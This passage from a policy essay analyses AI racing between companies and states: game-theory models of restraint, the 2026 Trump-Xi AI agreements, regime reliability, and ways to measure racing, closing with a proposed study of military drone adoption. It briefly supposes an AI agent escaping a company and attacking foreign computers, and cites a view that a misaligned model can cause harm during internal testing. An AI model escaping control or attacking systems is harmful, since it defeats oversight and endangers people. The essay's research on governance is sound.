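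Restraint also depends on seeing what a rival has built. If new models stay hidden inside a company for a while, a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is moderate, because firms can then tolerate less delay. With safety research at half speed, the formulas imply that firms can tolerate a delay about seven times as long when the risk is 0.9 as when it is 0.6.

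At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said they would favor slowing down if everyone else did, but Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that would each stop if the other did, but that each suspect their rival may never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster is certain. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms almost always stop.

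Faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped when both would otherwise have stopped immediately. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

The models rely on different conditions, so a policy that satisfies one may do little for another.

| Source | What makes restraint possible |
|---|---|
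| Katzke and Futerman | Each side thinks the other is likely enough to hold back |
| Stafford and Trager | The gap is right and ordinary AI is not too profitable |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Small leads are not decisive, so openness makes the race safer |
| Roussel and colleagues | Leaders see losing control as very costly compared with winning |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | The risk is high enough and hidden models soon come to light |
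| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | Each side trusts the other to be willing to stop |

### When racing is the rational choice

Katzke and Futerman's own paper contains a good argument for racing. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence, and it considers either a Chinese victory or a Chinese accident as bad as its own destruction. Racing then looks safer, with a 10 percent chance of disaster instead of 20 percent, even though the government fully understands that it is endangering humanity.

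An agreement would change the decision only if it brought the 20 percent below 10. If inspections could do that, holding back would be safer; otherwise, a government that cared only about its own survival would be right to race. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well inspections would work, a practical question that cannot be answered with game theory.

Racing is also rational if the danger is small. With no risk of disaster, A and B in the earlier example would together want exactly 1, so neither would gain from an agreement. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued against a ban on superintelligence in 2025, saying it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues note that the institute pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese company that had just announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

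But this argument holds only if the rival would race whatever the United States did. If China would slow down when it saw the United States slow down, racing would rule out the better option, in which both slow down. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that winning would protect democracy, since whoever controlled a weapon decisive against foreign rivals would have the same advantage at home.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

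When Xi Jinping visited the White House in late September 2026, he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted limits, according to the Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to create a safety channel, but *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported only that they would continue a dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were no specific new AI developments. A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star reported.

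The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on AI chip exports to China, the opposite of the exchange that Stafford and Trager describe. The same day as the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders as still divided over international rules.

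The most specific result came on November 20, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither side had explained how the new agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

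An incident channel could help with private information. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. The military pledge is much harder to check, because an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether an officer considered a target or simply pressed a button. Neither measure would slow AI development, so neither side has yet had to make the concessions that make a real bargain difficult.

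### Are promises from one-man regimes worth less?

The models of racing treat each country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues admit that this leaves out domestic politics, such as an American president's need to win elections. Regime type could affect a bargain by changing how easily a leader can make a promise and how far others believe it.

As Gaddafi's case suggests, a ruler who needs nobody's consent can make and break promises quickly. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that a dictator's threats are as credible as a democracy's when insiders can punish the leader for backing down, and less credible when they cannot. Promises may work similarly, but only if the insiders want the ruler to keep them. Generals who opposed a limit on AI, for example, would not punish a ruler for breaking it.

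Small differences in reliability add up over a long agreement. A ruler with an 80 percent chance of keeping a promise in any given year has about a 33 percent chance of keeping it for five years. At 95 percent a year, the chance is about 77 percent. In Katzke and Futerman's example, when mutual restraint is worth 10, a rival needs to be only 11 percent sure that the ruler will keep the promise, so either ruler would be reliable enough. When restraint is worth 3, the rival needs to be more than 50 percent sure, and only the more reliable ruler would qualify. A reputation for unpredictability would therefore do the most harm when the benefits of an agreement were modest. It would also make rivals more likely to suspect that the ruler is the type in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops.

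However, personalist rulers often expect to stay in power for a long time, so they have reason to care whether others will deal with them again. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, so Xi can expect to face the consequences of a broken agreement. An American president leaves after eight years at most. Barack Obama made the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. An informal understanding between Trump and Xi on AI would be just as easy for the next president to abandon.

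A treaty would bind the United States more firmly and give China better reason to believe an American promise, but 67 senators would have to support it. The United States would still need to know what was happening in Chinese laboratories. The treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, which helped the Soviet Union break it in secret.

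## How could AI racing be measured so that regimes can be compared?

A researcher comparing how hard different regimes race toward dangerous AI has to know what is happening in the laboratories of every country in the study, just as a government has to know what is happening in a rival's laboratories to check whether it is keeping a treaty. Researchers have largely solved this problem for wars and nuclear weapons programs. Their yearly records of disputes and weapons programs cover most of the world over several decades and include enough democracies, party dictatorships, juntas and personalist regimes to compare.

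AI has no such record, and experts do not agree on what it would contain. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert papers, notes that its contributors do not share a definition of a race. It also cites an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone.

### How coding changed the nuclear result

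Even dating a bomb program takes judgment. Way and Weeks checked their result against a second list of program dates, by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke. Personalist regimes pursued nuclear weapons at 3.3 times the rate of other regimes on the Singh and Way dates (7 against 2.1 percent), but at only twice the rate on Jo and Gartzke's (5.4 against 2.7 percent). The table shows some of the countries on which the lists disagree.

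| Country | Pursuit of a bomb, Singh and Way | Weapons program, Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970–2003 | None |
| Egypt | 1965–1974 | None |
| Australia | 1961–1973 | None |
| Taiwan | 1967–1977 | 1976 only |
| Iraq | 1982–1995 | 1973–2002 |
| Sweden | None | 1946–1969 |
| Yugoslavia | None | 1953–1963 and 1982–1987 |

Libya adds 34 years of personalist pursuit to the first list only. Sweden, a democracy, adds 24 years to the second list only, because Singh and Way judged that it had explored the option without pursuing it. Both differences make the gap between personalist regimes and the rest narrower in the second list, although Iraq's longer program widens it. Neither list was compiled carelessly. Sweden came close to being able to build a bomb but never decided to, and a coder has to choose which fact counts.

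Once Way and Weeks added control variables, the order reversed. In their model of countries with large enough economies to attempt a program, personalist regimes had about 5 times the odds of other regimes on the Singh and Way dates and 6.1 times on Jo and Gartzke's. The result held when they removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time. The choice of dates changed the size of the effect but not its direction, because the finding does not depend on any single country. But in a comparison of the United States and China, one disputed judgment about either country could reverse the answer.

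### What could stand in for racing?

The table lists six things that researchers could record in place of program dates.

| Measure | What it mostly captures | Whose behavior | Data in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | Capability | Companies | Detailed estimates, with wide margins for China and some companies |
| Public spending on AI | Capability | The state | Contracts and grants in the United States, contracts in parts of Europe |
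| Time between testing and release | Speed and danger | Companies | Accounts from testers |
| Share of effort spent on safety | Danger | Companies | Occasional announcements, with no common accounting |
| Weakening of rules | Danger, if the rule had any effect | Both | Public texts that someone has to interpret |
| Refusal of agreements | Unwillingness to accept limits | The state | Lists of signatories |

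Computing power is the measure with the best data. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Yam News reported in October that China's share would be about 18 percent if measured by number of chips, because many of its chips are less powerful.

The errors are also mainly in the figures for one side, China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power, with a likely range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the estimate for the rest of China's chips is right, its total could be from about 1.6 to 2.9 million. A separate Epoch AI dataset, *AI Chip Owners*, leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese figures.

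Companies own most of these chips, which is a bigger problem for comparing regimes. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The "China" category in its ownership data covers companies based there, not the Chinese government. About 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what it calls "sovereign AI", projects that foreign governments support to further their national interests. But Epoch AI notes that even these projects seem to belong mostly to companies.

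Growth in computing power also reflects how many customers a company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 capacity to serve users, a larger share than the year before, so its research capacity grew more slowly than the total. Growth also depends on how many chips factories can deliver. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. Chip supply could explain this slowdown, so it doesn't show that companies have raced less since 2023.

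Public spending can at least be attributed to the state. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US public spending on AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. More than three-quarters of the public money went out as grants, mainly through the Department of Health and Human Services. This measure therefore includes medical research grants but leaves out even the largest training runs by companies. The European figures leave out grants and often record a contract's maximum value rather than what the government paid, and the spending data do not cover China.

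Counting state-backed supercomputers would include China in the comparison, but it produces a strange ranking. By 2025, China had 85, Europe and Central Asia had 44, and North America had 41. This measure puts China far ahead of the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

The time between testing and release comes closer to the definition of racing, because a developer that cuts it gains speed by giving up safety work. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers said they got days with a model before its release instead of the weeks they used to get. They often share one connection with capped use, so a week of access may allow much less than a week of testing. These are anecdotes from people who depend on the companies' goodwill for access. Researchers could build a dataset from the safety reports that developers publish,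 but it would leave out developers that publish none, which may be the least careful.

Even exact release dates would miss danger that arises before release. A company can use a model internally long before the public sees it, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, since a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. It would be better to measure from the date a company first lets a model act on the company's own computers, but usually only the company knows that date.

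The share of effort spent on safety is harder to measure. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so companies can reasonably disagree about whether to count that work as safety. Company announcements are not a reliable measure of the share. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team in 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. A high share would not prove restraint either. In Gan's model of three labs, a larger safety share leads each lab to put more into capability research as well.

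Companies are also disclosing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a measure of how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, according to a United Nations University article. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the training time and dataset size of several of their largest models.

Laws are public, but counting them reveals little about racing. By Stanford HAI's count, the United States passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025 and China passed one. China regulates AI largely through agency rules, such as the labeling requirements for AI-generated content it finalized in March 2025. The American count includes a law that makes websites take down intimate deepfakes, but not President Trump's 2025 revocation of Biden's order on AI safety. A useful dataset would record, for each change, whether it let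 developers test less or release sooner and whether officials gave a rival as the reason.

Refusing to sign an agreement is a clear act by a government, but most AI agreements so far have required very little. At a Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported. China signed it. Measuring racing by refusals would therefore rank Britain, which produced one notable AI model that year, above China, which produced 30.

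### Why a fast developer may not be racing

Better data would not be enough to measure racing, because racing is the difference between what a company does and what it would do without competitors. Suppose that company A tests each new model for two weeks and company B for six. If A would test for two weeks even without competitors, and B would test for ten, then only B is racing, even though it tests for longer, because A's short testing comes from carelessness rather than competition.

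Data on testing times would not distinguish a ruler who cuts testing because of rivals from one who never cared about testing and would be just as dangerous without a rival. The difference matters because an agreement with other countries could slow the first ruler but would not stop the second from skipping tests.

A measure of racing should also separate speed from danger, because researchers disagree about whether faster development is more dangerous. In the collection on the AI race, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster and more open development could make conflict less likely, because rivals would spend less time guessing at each other's abilities. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is dangerous because it leads developers to cut corners. Counting every acceleration as dangerous would assume that Brundage is right without testing his view.

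Researchers could estimate the missing baseline by looking at what developers do when a rival surprises them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that a competitor's breakthrough pushes others to release quickly, often by cutting planned tests short, but does not measure the effect. In one suggestive case, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward after DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025. Researchers could compare the average testing time of models released in the two months before such a surprise with that of models released in the two months after. If the average fell from 30 days to 20, the ten-day drop would be a first estimate of racing.

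That estimate could easily be wrong. A company can respond only with models that are nearly ready, and those may need less testing anyway. A new chip or a published method can speed up both companies at once. The comparison also measures only how a company reacts to one more surprise, so a company that always races as hard as it can would show no reaction.

Written plans would help detect constant racing. If a company or ministry set a testing schedule before it faced serious competition, later departures from the schedule are evidence of pressure. Records of motives, which lawsuits sometimes make public, can also help. In a 2015 email disclosed this way, Altman suggested to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

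Another test is whether developers slow down when a rival suffers a setback. If American companies are racing against China, export controls that slow China down should let the companies take more time. If they keep the same pace, they may be racing one another, or not racing at all. This test would help distinguish a contest between states from ordinary commercial competition, which data on speed alone cannot do.

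### Two countries are not enough

Stanford HAI counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain had one each. The computing power used for training is even more concentrated. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all of it.

The United States and China differ not only in regime but also in wealth, access to chips and position in the race, and any of these could explain a difference in how they behave. More frequent data would not help much, because ten years of monthly figures would give 240 observations but still only one comparison between a democracy and a dictatorship. Scholars also disagree about whether Xi Jinping has turned China into a personalist regime. If he has not, there is no personalist regime at the frontier,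 and data from the frontier could not test the finding about personalist rulers.

Researchers can get more cases by studying decisions or leaders instead of countries. Koch did this with decisions to speed up bomb programs. *Who Pursues the Bomb?* (Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues, 2024) uses leader-years, which count each leader separately in each year, because a country can change leaders within a year. In January 1966 Indira Gandhi, who had studied at Oxford, succeeded Lal Bahadur Shastri, who had studied in India, and a single entry for India in 1966 would combine them. In AI, the US government's decisions on Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 would count as separate cases. This could show whether one president allows more risk than another, but not whether democracies allow more risk than other regimes, because all the American cases would come from a democracy.

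Including more countries would supply the missing variety of regimes. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) covers 47 countries and territories, including Russia, Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, and records which parts of the AI supply chain each one holds. The data also show that these holdings follow government policy only loosely. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of these activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam hosts four activities, while its own companies hold one position. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its activities establishes that the government is in control.

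Few of these countries build frontier models, so a study would have to look at a lesser technology, such as drones or surveillance software. Researchers had often assumed that the same causes drive the pursuit of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But Matsuura and colleagues found that leaders who had studied in Western countries with nuclear weapons were more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons, and less likely to pursue chemical and biological ones. The causes of pursuing drones and frontier AI may also differ, so a regime's interest in drones may not show how much it wants frontier AI.

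Suppliers can also create differences between regimes. Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann found that dictatorships became disproportionately likely to seek armed drones after China began exporting them in about 2011. The United States had sold armed drones to very few countries, mostly close allies. Researchers who ignored this might conclude that dictators had become more interested in drones, when the main change was that China was willing to sell to them.

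Comparing a country with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because factors that stay the same, such as location, can't explain a change. Way and Weeks did this in one of their checks, and personalist rule still predicted the pursuit of nuclear weapons. The obvious equivalent for AI, comparing China before and after Xi concentrated power, would be hard to interpret because nearly everything about AI has changed in every country over the same period. Xi became party leader in November 2012, weeks after a program called AlexNet won an image recognition contest and set off the modern AI boom.

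Experiments can separate causes that occur together in history. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo presented members of Israel's parliament with an imaginary crisis and randomly varied the information about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when the public favored it. Researchers could run a similar experiment asking officials whether they would deploy an AI system before its tests were complete. Half of the officials would read that colleagues could remove the leader after an accident, and the other half would read that nobody could.

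War games go further by letting players react to each other. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, players act as the leaders of governments and companies. In 2024, its organizers published lessons from 43 games, including how destabilizing a race can be. A researcher could give some teams a cabinet that can dismiss the leader and leave other teams without one. But officials from personalist regimes are unlikely to take part freely, and players, like the volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, do not risk prison if they lose. These games can test a mechanism such as accountability much better than they can compare real regimes.

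### A study that could count against transfer

The most practical test may be to study drones and other weapons that use AI to find or follow targets, rather than frontier AI. Governments of every type buy them, and a ruler or defense ministry decides when they enter service. Several governments often buy the same weapon from the same seller, so researchers can compare how different regimes handle it.

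Each case would be one government's adoption of one such weapon. The outcome would be the number of days between the weapon's delivery and its assignment to an operational unit, which is the time available for testing and training. Researchers would compare adoptions made within two years after a rival bought a similar weapon with all other adoptions, which would serve as an estimate of what governments do without pressure. They would identify rivals in advance from existing lists of rival states, like those Way and Weeks used in their checks. The table illustrates the comparison with invented figures.

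| | No recent purchase by a rival | Recent purchase by a rival | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist regimes | 90 days | 50 days | −40 days |
| Other regimes | 120 days | 100 days | −20 days |

Personalist regimes here test for 30 fewer days than the others even when no rival is pressing them, which reflects carelessness rather than racing. The estimate of racing is in the last column, where pressure from a rival shortens testing by 20 more days in personalist regimes than in the others.

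The study would leave out weapons bought in the middle of a war, when any government might hurry. Coders would score each regime with the eight Way and Weeks questions before anyone looked at the testing times. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's database of arms transfers lists many of the purchases, but mostly by year, so exact dates would have to come from contracts, press reports and satellite images. Secretive governments would leave more gaps in the data, and the result would be much weaker if the missing cases were mostly personalist.

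Suppose researchers found 300 adoptions, split evenly among the four groups, and testing times within each group had a standard deviation of 30 days. The margin of error on the 20-day difference would be about ±14 days. In practice it would be somewhat larger, because purchases by the same government tend to resemble one another.

A clear difference would support applying the war and bomb findings to military AI. It would not show whether they apply to frontier AI, where companies set much of the pace and an accident could harm everyone. An estimate near zero, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out a difference of 20 days, would count against applying the findings to AI. The theory should be likely to hold for military AI, because the state is the buyer, the ruler is in command and the rival is known. If personalist rulers do not cut testing more than others in this setting, there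 is little reason to expect them to race harder on frontier AI, where they have less control.
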